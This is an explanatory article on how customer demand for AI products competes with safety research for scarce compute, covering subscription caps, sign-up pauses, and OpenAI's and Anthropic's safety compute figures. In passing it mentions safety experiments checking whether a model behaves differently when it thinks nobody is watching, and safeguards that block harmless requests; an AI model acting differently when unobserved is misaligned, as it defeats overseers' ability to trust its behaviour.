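# Commercial pressure on AI labs: consumer demand, limited capacity and safety research

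## What do AI labs sell, and why does serving customers compete with research?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, earn money by selling access to them. They also do research, partly to make the next model stronger and partly to understand and reduce the harm models may cause. Serving customers and doing research use the same specialized chips, and the labs have fewer than they want. People inside and outside the companies therefore disagree about whether paying customers crowd out safety work or fund it.

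The five largest frontier developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs, and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances and hardware. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sells similar products on a smaller scale. OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest to study because they do little besides sell and improve models. Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses some to serve cloud customers.

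### The products

Labs let people use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for free up to a limit, though every answer still uses chip time. They also sell monthly subscriptions in tiers that differ mainly in how much use they allow. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Pro, the top tier, costs $200 a month and allows 20 times the usage of ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 in 2023. At those prices, Pro costs half as much per unit of usage allowed, so the heaviest users get the lowest rate. Because a subscription is a flat fee, the lab's costs rise when a subscriber uses it more, but its income from that subscriber doesn't. OpenAI temporarily stopped selling the $200 plan when chips ran short in September 2026.

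Companies can buy plans for their staff or pay for what they use. Developers who build a model into their own software pay by use, through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The lab charges them by the number of tokens, which are fragments of words, so more use means more income. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers paying by consumption. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.) Demand for Anthropic's products therefore comes mostly from other businesses rather than individual consumers.

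Frontier models gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years of ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but the number of users is a poor measure of the load on the chips. Someone who asks for a recipe counts as one user, and so does someone who has a model work on a software project for an afternoon. Long tasks like this are becoming more common. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can operate a desktop computer to fill in forms and move between web pages, and Osmonbekov notes that it can use up a subscriber's allowance faster than the company's previous flagship did.

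### What the chips do

Compute is the industry's word for computing power from AI chips. People measure it in chip-hours, in the electrical power that data centers can draw, or in money spent. These measures don't rise or fall in proportion to one another, because newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar.

Training produces a model by using chips to adjust billions of internal numbers, over weeks or months, until the model predicts or acts well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers try out an idea before risking a full training run on it, or study an existing model. The categories overlap a little, because inference includes some research as well as customer service. For example, someone testing whether a model will help build a weapon asks it thousands of questions, which the chips process in the same way as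 a customer's.

"Safety" in this debate can mean research, safeguards or commitments, and a lab can be strong on one while neglecting another. Safety research aims to understand and reduce the harm models may cause. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and the evaluation of risks. Safeguards are protections that run while a model is in use, such as a filter that screens requests for help with malware. They use chip time for as long as the product is on sale and can annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. Safety commitments are promises, most of them in a published safety framework, about which tests and protections a lab requires before it trains or releases a model. Making a promise uses no chips, but keeping it is expensive when that means delaying a launch or turning down a sale.

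### One chip, one hour

An AI lab can use an hour on one of its chips to answer customers, whom it can bill this month. It can instead use that hour to train a stronger model, which may bring in much more money, but later and only if the model turns out well. Or it can run a safety experiment, for example to test whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The experiment produces knowledge, but possibly no revenue.

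Labs can't save unused chip time for later. When demand is low, researchers can use idle chips without taking capacity from customers. At busy times, using chips for research means that some customers go without.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue the lab forgoes when it uses chips for research instead of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, so each dollar of chip time spent on customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue.

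That ratio makes the business look better than it is. It is an average, and the next hour of service may earn less than the last. It also leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for some of their own customers, which Anthropic doesn't pay for directly. Epoch AI estimates that including them would have raised Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025 by about a quarter. If the same proportion held in 2026, the seven dollars would fall to about three and a half. Even at that rate, it is expensive to give a researcher an hour that customers are waiting to buy.

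Serving customers took a minority of Anthropic's compute spending, about 27% by the figures above. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, likewise reports that less than a third of the total went to customers and most went to research and development. That R&D total includes capability research, meaning work to make models more capable, so it doesn't show how much went to safety research.

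Customers can still crowd out research, even though research already has the larger share, mainly because their demands are urgent. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and Kahn reports that contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A business whose software stops working because Claude is overloaded can move to a competitor the same week. If a safety experiment slips by a month, the lab loses no contract, and probably nobody outside the lab hears about it. In a shortage, this difference would favor customers even at a lab whose managers cared a great deal about the experiment.

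### Why the labs don't just buy more chips

AI labs are expanding their computing capacity on a scale with few precedents. The data centers that OpenAI uses could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 figure is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick, up from about 100,000 two years before. That many chips running around the clock would provide about 41 million chip-hours a day.

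Anthropic's compute spending started smaller than OpenAI's and has grown faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

Demand has kept growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares the companies by run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's recorded sales at $17 billion for the three months to September, up from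 $1.4 billion a year earlier.

A lab that needs more chips cannot easily get them from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but other firms own or have already rented the rest. New hardware takes weeks or months to install, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data center and part of a second. Its regular suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also competitors, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

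A lab that needs capacity right away pays extra for it, and the extra cost appears in Anthropic's results. The table combines figures from the company's filings, as reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Forlini, Nolan and Dina, 2026).

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
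| Compute and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Staff | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Short-term deals accounted for $5.0 billion, about half, of the third-quarter compute bill. According to the filing, they cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on those deals. That explanation is a little self-serving, because the quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, more than three times the loss. Still, revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72. An extra chip-hour bought at short notice now costs Anthropic more than its average chip-hour, whoever uses it.

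Serving customers looks better for research over several years. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces better AI. Revenue from customers increases the number of chips a lab will have next year, some of which researchers will use, but it can't increase the number the lab has this week.

### When one chip can't stand in for another

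All this assumes that a lab can move an hour of computing time from one use to another. Economists call goods fungible when any unit can replace any other, and Anthropic has worked hard to make its compute fungible. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, the company runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Forlini adds AMD's chips and describes a "proprietary orchestration layer," software that decides which work goes to which chips at which cloud company. The better that software works, the more closely Anthropic's compute resembles a single pool shared by customers, model builders and safety researchers.

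By the company's own account, though, the software took "years of significant investment to build," which suggests that the chips are far from interchangeable without it. Code tuned for a TPU needs rework before it runs well on an Nvidia chip. A large training run also needs many thousands of chips in constant, very fast communication, which usually means chips on one site. The same number spread over half a dozen rented data centers can serve customers but is close to useless for training a frontier model. Most safety experiments have looser requirements. Many use a small model or put questions to a finished one, so they could run on the capacity that serves customers. A lab can therefore easily fit them in when customer demand is low and displace them when it is high.

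Labs can't redirect some chips to research. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, OpenAI receives a share of some of the revenue but, as Epoch AI points out, has no operational control over the machines, so it can't give them to its researchers. About half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies paying for Gemini. DeepMind can't easily take back chips that Google has already rented out.

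### People, attention and time

Commercial work uses resources other than chips, including staff, though the best data is on chips. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of what it spent on compute, and $1.1 billion of that was pay in shares, according to Dina. A year earlier the quarterly figure was $489 million. The shortage of people who know in detail how a frontier model works matters more here than the money. A safety team would want its tools built by the same engineers who can keep a model running across thousands of chips, and they can't do both jobs in the same week.

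Managers' attention is harder to measure. In Sozai's transcript *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the interviewer mentions having heard that the guest, who deals with compute at Anthropic, at one point met daily about how to allocate it, to whom and why. This is weak evidence, since the remark is secondhand and the transcript comes from a third party, but it is plausible for a company whose compute bill rose by more than 75% from one quarter to the next.

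Labs also face time pressure. Once a model is trained, each further week of testing delays revenue from customers and gives rivals more time to release something better. More chips can shorten some of the testing, since a lab can run automated tests side by side. They help much less when outside experts need several days with a model to find out what they can persuade it to do, or when someone has to work out what an odd test result means before launch.

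## What do labs do when demand exceeds their capacity?

Most businesses with more customers than stock raise prices until demand matches supply. Frontier labs that can't get more chips quickly do some of this, but they also ration access. They limit how much each subscriber can use, steer people toward cheaper models, release new models slowly and occasionally stop selling subscriptions. The shortage affects different people depending on which measure a lab uses.

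### Who goes without

Usage caps limit how much a customer may use a model in a given period, and they affect almost only heavy users. The size of a cap is hard to determine. OpenAI sells a shared allowance for Codex, its coding tool, and Work, a companion tool for other long tasks. The allowance "does not correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks," according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. How much use it allows depends on the model, the task and the settings. Fast mode uses up the allowance 2.5 times as quickly as standard mode, and Ultrafast mode 8 times as quickly. Anthropic hasn't published token figures for its weekly caps, according to Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026). Subscribers would therefore struggle to notice if a lab slightly tightened a cap without announcing it.

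A weekly cap limits a subscriber's total use. A shorter cap, such as the five-hour windows that both OpenAI and Anthropic have used, stops people from using up the whole week's allowance in one afternoon, when everyone else is working. A lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so it can serve more people with the same hardware if they spread their work over the day.

Peak-hour limits tighten the usage cap when demand is highest. They restrict people who work office hours but hardly affect someone who can leave a coding job running overnight. Anthropic removed its peak-hour limits in 2026, according to *The Raise That Is a Cut*, a post by the software blogger paddo (2026).

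Labs can also use less compute per answer by making a smaller or older model the default. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Plus subscribers could use it in Work and Codex, but the best model in their ordinary chat window was still the older GPT-5.6 Sol. People who subscribed to get the new model will notice such a choice, though those who never look at the model menu may not.

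Delaying a rollout affects the same eager customers, but only temporarily. OpenAI released Astra first to a few business customers, then to subscribers over several days. It gave paying users one usage reset, which refills their allowance, for each day they waited. The resets use chip time later, so OpenAI postponed demand past the launch week more than it reduced it.

Charging by use (metered billing) favors customers who can pay, usually businesses rather than students and hobbyists. Labs have mostly added metering to subscriptions instead of replacing them. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell credits to subscribers who reach a usage cap, and OpenAI also sells immediate resets of the cap, according to its *How resets work in Codex*.

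Open price increases stand out less than changes to what a given price buys. Paddo argues that people should read every capacity announcement as a pricing announcement, because the usage allowance is the only part of a flat subscription that a lab can easily change. This is true for heavy users, but someone who uses a tenth of the allowance loses nothing when the lab cuts it by a fifth.

In a sign-up pause, a lab temporarily stops selling new subscriptions but keeps its existing subscribers. The pause affects people who aren't customers yet or who want to upgrade. They have less to complain about than subscribers who lose something they've paid for, but the lab gives up the money they would have paid, and some of them will buy from a competitor.

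If a lab doesn't act in time, customers find out about the shortage through errors. Between March 30 and April 1, 2025, after OpenAI launched a popular new feature, many people couldn't log in or create accounts, and the company temporarily restricted access from some regions to reduce the load. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* attributes the trouble to unexpected load on account services and related infrastructure, so the cause wasn't simply a shortage of AI chips. These failures rationed access much more arbitrarily than a cap would have, because they shut out whoever happened to try at a busy moment.

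### Why flat fees make heavy users costly

Subscribers who pay a flat fee have no financial reason to limit their use, even though each request takes up time on the lab's chips. Their use still stayed limited when they typed every question by hand. An agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, can keep running while the subscriber sleeps.

The heaviest users are a small group. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and a little over 35 million people, about 3% of that number, built things with Work and Codex each week, according to *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026). The table compares what OpenAI earns from three of its plans, counting the usage in a $20 Plus plan as one unit. The figure for the $100 plan is from April 2026, when OpenAI introduced it with five times the Codex usage of Plus, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches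 $100 ChatGPT Pro for heavier Codex use*. The table leaves out the plan's temporary initial bonus.

| Plan | Monthly price | Units of usage | Revenue per unit if fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Pro, $100 | $100 | 5 | $20 |
| Pro, $200 | $200 | 20 | $10 |

OpenAI receives half as much revenue per unit from a $200 subscriber who uses the full allowance as from a Plus subscriber who does. Suppose that serving one unit costs the company $12. A Plus subscriber who uses the full allowance leaves it with $8 a month. A $200 subscriber who does the same costs $240 to serve, so OpenAI loses $40. If that subscriber uses only half the allowance, the company keeps $80. A generous plan can therefore be profitable as long as most buyers don't use most of it, but it also attracts heavy users.

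Labs lose more than this in a shortage, because the chips could have served a business that pays by the token. Paddo cites one anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News who pays $800 a month for a set of accounts on Claude Max, Anthropic's plan for heavy individual users. He estimates that he gets about $12,000 worth of tokens at API prices, which are well above what the tokens cost Anthropic to produce. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on compute for customers. If API prices have about the same markup, his tokens cost about $1,700 to produce, roughly twice what he pays. Anthropic would break even on him only if the markup were about fifteenfold.

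### ChatGPT Plus, November 2023

OpenAI introduced a way to build custom versions of ChatGPT at its first developer conference in early November 2023, and usage surged afterward. On November 14, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company would stop accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). He wrote that the surge had exceeded OpenAI's capacity and that the company wanted the service to work well for everyone using it.

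The pause covered only new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. People who wanted one could ask the app to notify them when sales resumed, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI halts new ChatGPT Plus sign-ups amid high demand* (2023) reports. OpenAI began selling Plus again in mid-December, about a month after the pause began.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, its most capable model, on July 16, 2026. The next day, the company's annualized revenue had its largest one-day rise, according to *Kimi K3发布三天后暂停新会员订阅，月之暗面称算力已逼近极限* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. By July 19, Moonshot had stopped selling new subscriptions. In a post quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), it wrote that demand over 48 hours had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity."

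Moonshot's halt on new subscriptions applied only to consumer plans, and existing subscribers kept all their benefits, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Moonshot promised to reopen sales in batches as new chips arrived. On July 21 it still hadn't announced a timetable, according to Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026). It did announce that future subscriptions would separate Kimi Code, its coding product, from the website, app and work tools, so that it could match chips to demand more precisely. This would make sense if coding customers used far more compute than other subscribers for the same fee.

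Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot probably hadn't foreseen how popular K3 would be, and that the model needs a great deal of compute. US-led restrictions also keep the most advanced chips out of China, so Moonshot had fewer sources of additional compute. It planned to publish K3's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so other companies could run K3 on their own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their flagship models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes publishing weights as a way to turn other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. However, much of the revenue from those users goes to someone else.

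Companies that build on the labs' models have also temporarily stopped accepting new sign-ups. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, announced in June 2026 that it would gradually reopen sign-ups for individual plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, over a couple of weeks. According to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026), existing users approaching their limits would see prompts to upgrade to a more expensive plan.

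### The $200 ChatGPT plan, September 2026

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 9 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product for Codex and ChatGPT, called demand for it "unprecedented" and warned that a pause might follow. The next day OpenAI stopped selling the $200 Pro plan to new customers and to subscribers who wanted to upgrade. The company had run short of compute again, even though its compute had grown more than ninefold since the year of the Plus pause. Osmonbekov reports that Sottiaux said the Pro plan put the most strain on the company's systems, and that OpenAI wanted "the smallest step that allows us to continue giving the broadest access possible."

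Existing subscribers kept the $200 Pro plan. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, everyone else could still buy the $100 Pro plan, Plus, the cheaper Go plan, API access or an enterprise account. OpenAI had stopped new sign-ups only for the plan that earned it the least per unit of usage. That supports Sottiaux's description of the pause as a small step, and it was also the cheapest option for the company.

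Sales of the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan were due to resume on September 30, after a pause of almost three weeks, at the same price but with a smaller allowance. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* that the new allowance was worth roughly half the old one at API prices. OpenAI argued that subscribers would lose less than half in practice. It had just released cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so each dollar of allowance bought more usage, and it promised not to bring back the plan's five-hour limit. Neither change would help much with a job that needed Astra and used up the full weekly allowance.

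An early version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* said that anyone who had the plan in the week before September 29 could keep the old allowance through October 29. Their usage would then also be halved, with $200 buying 10 units instead of 20. If the other plans still offered what they had in April, subscribers who used their full allowance would have paid $20 per unit on all three plans, with no bulk discount.

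At the same time, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan for heavy users that includes its fastest mode, Ultrafast. It had run out of capacity for these users a few weeks earlier, but the plan could still make sense because a higher price brings in more money per subscriber and the fast mode may not use the same chips. Keverenge mentions an unconfirmed suggestion that Ultrafast runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes a different kind of AI chip.

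The cut to the $200 plan never reached existing subscribers. After they complained, Sottiaux wrote on October 29, "We heard your kind feedback and won’t be reducing usage limits for Pro 200," as McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. His post also announced a doubling of limits on all the Pro plans, but most $200 subscribers did not get it. According to the later version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, only $200 subscribers on the reduced allowance had it doubled, which returned them to the old level. Limits doubled on the $100 and $500 plans and stayed the same on Plus. On the April figures, the $100 and $200 plans would now both cost $10 per unit, while Plus would cost $20.

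OpenAI went from turning customers away to doubling allowances in exactly seven weeks. Even if complaints prompted the increase, OpenAI needed the computing capacity to support it. Either new hardware had arrived, the models needed less compute per task, demand had fallen after the launch, or OpenAI had moved chips from some other use. Sottiaux promised "better models and other efficiency improvements" in the future, but he didn't explain what had made this increase possible.

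Some subscribers also complained in November, when OpenAI was merging the limits for ChatGPT and Codex, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*.

### Anthropic's caps in 2026

Anthropic mostly kept selling and adjusted how much its subscribers could use. In May 2026 it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its coding tool, on most paid plans. On May 13 it also raised the weekly limits by 50% until July 13, then extended the increase to July 19, August 31 and finally September 13.

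On August 29 Anthropic announced that it would "permanently" raise the standard weekly limits by 25% from September 14. A temporary offer in effect that day had already raised them by 50%, so subscribers' limits would fall from 150% to 125% of the original level, a cut of about 17%.

Many readers felt that Anthropic had tried to present a cut as a gift. Some coverage claimed that the company had deleted its announcement and reposted it with an admission of the cut. Paddo found that the original post was still up, and that a second post in the same thread, published in the same minute, gave the 17% figure. So Anthropic did disclose the cut, though it led with the number that sounded better. Paddo thinks the real mistake came in May. After sixteen weeks and several missed end dates, users had come to regard 150 as normal, and any return toward 100 would feel like a loss. That seems right, and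 it applies to OpenAI too, since a lab can refuse new customers much more easily than it can reduce what existing customers already have.

Saini reports that Anthropic said it chose the new level after working out how much Claude Code capacity it could provide sustainably. The cut took effect four days after OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan, and in the same quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute deals. The two competitors were short of chips at the same time, although they had different suppliers and products.

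Anthropic also faced a separate dispute over Fable 5, then its strongest model for the general public. It began to meter subscribers' use of the model in July and reversed the decision within two weeks. Paddo thinks the episode made it harder to end the Claude Code offer that month, because Anthropic would have had to defend two unpopular changes at once. This is a guess about the company's motives, but it is consistent with the dates.

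On June 15, 2026, Bonifacic's *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits* reported that some customers had sued and were seeking class-action status, which would let the case proceed on behalf of a whole group of subscribers. No court had yet ruled on the allegations. The lawsuit can't have been about the 17% cut, which Anthropic announced ten weeks later. Caps on a flat-fee plan invite this kind of dispute because subscribers pay in advance for an amount of service that the seller doesn't state in fixed units.

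### Did safety research lose chips?

None of the companies gave safety as a reason for these measures. Altman cited capacity and users' experience, Moonshot a shortage of compute, Sottiaux the strain on OpenAI's systems, and Anthropic the amount of service it could sustain. OpenAI does cite safety when that is its reason. In August 2026 it paused some work on Astra over concerns about the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). There is no good reason to suspect that safety was an undisclosed motive for the September pause, or to give OpenAI credit for it as a safety measure.

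The companies also didn't say what happened to research compute while customers were waiting. Moonshot came closest when it promised to put "all" its existing computing power into serving current subscribers, in a notice that 杨 (2026) reprints in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*. It probably meant the clusters that already served Kimi users, since using all its computing power this way would have meant stopping all training and experiments and cutting off its API customers. The notice doesn't mention research, including safety research.

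Sottiaux's remark that OpenAI was "pulling all the levers possible" is just as hard to interpret. He may have been including borrowing chips from researchers, which is one option a lab has, or he may have meant only usage caps and faster software. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

These episodes prove that compute was scarce, but not that safety research lost any of it. A lab might stop selling subscriptions because taking chips from its researchers didn't free up enough, or because it chose not to take any from them. Customers would see the same notice in both cases. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know how many chip-hours the safety teams used before, during and after the shortage.

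A sign-up pause is weak evidence that labs don't always put customers first. Anthropic spent only about 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's split was similar, it was using far more chips for research and development than it needed to keep selling the $200 plan during the three-week pause. Some of those chips were probably unsuitable or in the middle of a training run, but it's hard to believe all of them were. OpenAI seems to have decided that at least some research was worth more than these subscriptions.

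That research may have been almost entirely capability research, such as training the next model. A lab could protect that work while cutting safety experiments to make room for customers. The choice was also an easy one for OpenAI, because the people it turned away wanted its least profitable plan and it kept selling to businesses that pay per token.

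## How much computing power does safety research get?

OpenAI promised in 2023 to give safety research 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Anthropic reported in 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July. These figures are shares of different totals and cover different kinds of work, so they don't show which lab did more. Anthropic's figure comes to roughly 4% of all its compute. OpenAI's promise could have meant anywhere from about 0.5% to 20% of the chips it had at the end of 2025.

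### The Superalignment pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, gave themselves four years. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years," according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

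The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months.

A few days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that Superalignment's were far below the promised level. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for extra chip time, which the company called "flex" compute. The sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew,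 the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win it more compute. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Also in November 2023, OpenAI ran out of capacity for customers and stopped selling ChatGPT Plus for a month. Office politics and customer demand could each explain a shortage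 that winter, and Kahn's evidence doesn't show which did. Leike's remark about products suggests commercial pressure, but he didn't say that customers had received the chips his team wanted.

All the sources were anonymous. They feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never done so and would change the paperwork. Those are good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't judge which sources had a grudge. Leike made the complaint about compute under his own name, which makes the rest of the sources' account easier to believe.

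OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep rising with "the stakes of each new model." Both favored testing the models under development over theoretical work on future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they don't dispute what Leike said about compute.

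### What the 20% could have meant

The team almost certainly got far less than 20% of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI never defined its promise precisely, so it is harder to say whether the company broke it.

OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted work outside the Superalignment team toward the promise. But it couldn't fairly have counted all its safety work, because the announcement described the new effort as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

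The schedule was also unclear. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never found out whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or an uneven split, such as 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Providing most of the compute in the last year would have suited a plan to build an automated researcher first and then run many copies of it. It would also have let OpenAI put off most of the cost until after the people who made the promise had left.

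The words "secured to date" made an even bigger difference. Read literally, the pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had already secured in 2023, though some readers at the time took it to mean a fifth of everything the company would have over the next four years. OpenAI then grew enormously, and Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 it was using 10% to 15% of all the AI compute operating in the world.

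The table illustrates the difference using Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's data-center power, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. The comparison assumes that OpenAI had "secured" 0.2 gigawatts when it made the pledge and did not later increase the promised amount.

| What OpenAI may have promised | Share of its compute, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
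|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all its compute, including new chips | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of its 2023 compute in each year | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| A twentieth of its 2023 compute in each year | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI may have signed contracts by July 2023 for chips that arrived much later, which would make the promised amount larger. It may also have added capacity between July and December, which would make the promised amount smaller. Measuring by power also makes the share look larger, because newer chips do more work per watt. Counted in H100 equivalents, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.2% of the 2025 total instead of 2%.

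Kahn doesn't say how much compute the team received, so his evidence rules out 20% a year but not 5%, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The refused requests are the strongest evidence against OpenAI, because even a company that planned to deliver most of the compute later could have granted extra chip time to a team that was far below its promised total.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development during July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the share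 of Anthropic's AI research that AI does itself and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

That total leaves out the chips used to serve customers, which took about 27% of Anthropic's compute budget in the first half of 2026. If the other 73% all went to research and development, and if spending is a fair guide to chip use, the 6% for safety work would be about 4.4% of the company's compute. The true share is probably a little lower, because some chips are always idle or doing other jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a lab that uses 68% of its chips for research and development. At that level, Anthropic's 6% would be 4.1% of the total.

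Four percent of Anthropic's compute is still a large amount. If the July week was typical, the company spent about $360 million on compute for safety work in the first half of 2026, not far below the $433 million it spent on compute for all purposes in 2023. Its safety researchers can therefore run far more experiments than they could three years ago, although the same test costs more on the larger models they now study.

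Safety's share of research compute in a single week is a poor guide to its share over a year, because it depends on what else is running. Suppose safety experiments use 6 of 100 units of research compute in a week when a large training run uses 40. If the run ends and those 40 units go to customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% without any additional safety experiments. Anthropic also chose which week to publish and did its own counting, and a lab that presents itself as careful has some reason to count a borderline project as safety work. However, a company inventing a figure to impress people would choose one higher than 6%.

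The week also came before the worst of the shortage that autumn. To show whether customer demand takes computing power away from safety research, Anthropic would have to publish the same measurement for busy and quiet weeks, preferably in chip-hours as well as percentages.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't directly measure how much effort the company puts into safety. That is true of much of the work, but not of everything the Superalignment team wanted to do, since the team repeatedly asked for chips and didn't get them. A low share could therefore mean that a safety team has all the compute it can use or that it badly needs more. A lab could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many chip-hours its safety researchers requested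 and received.

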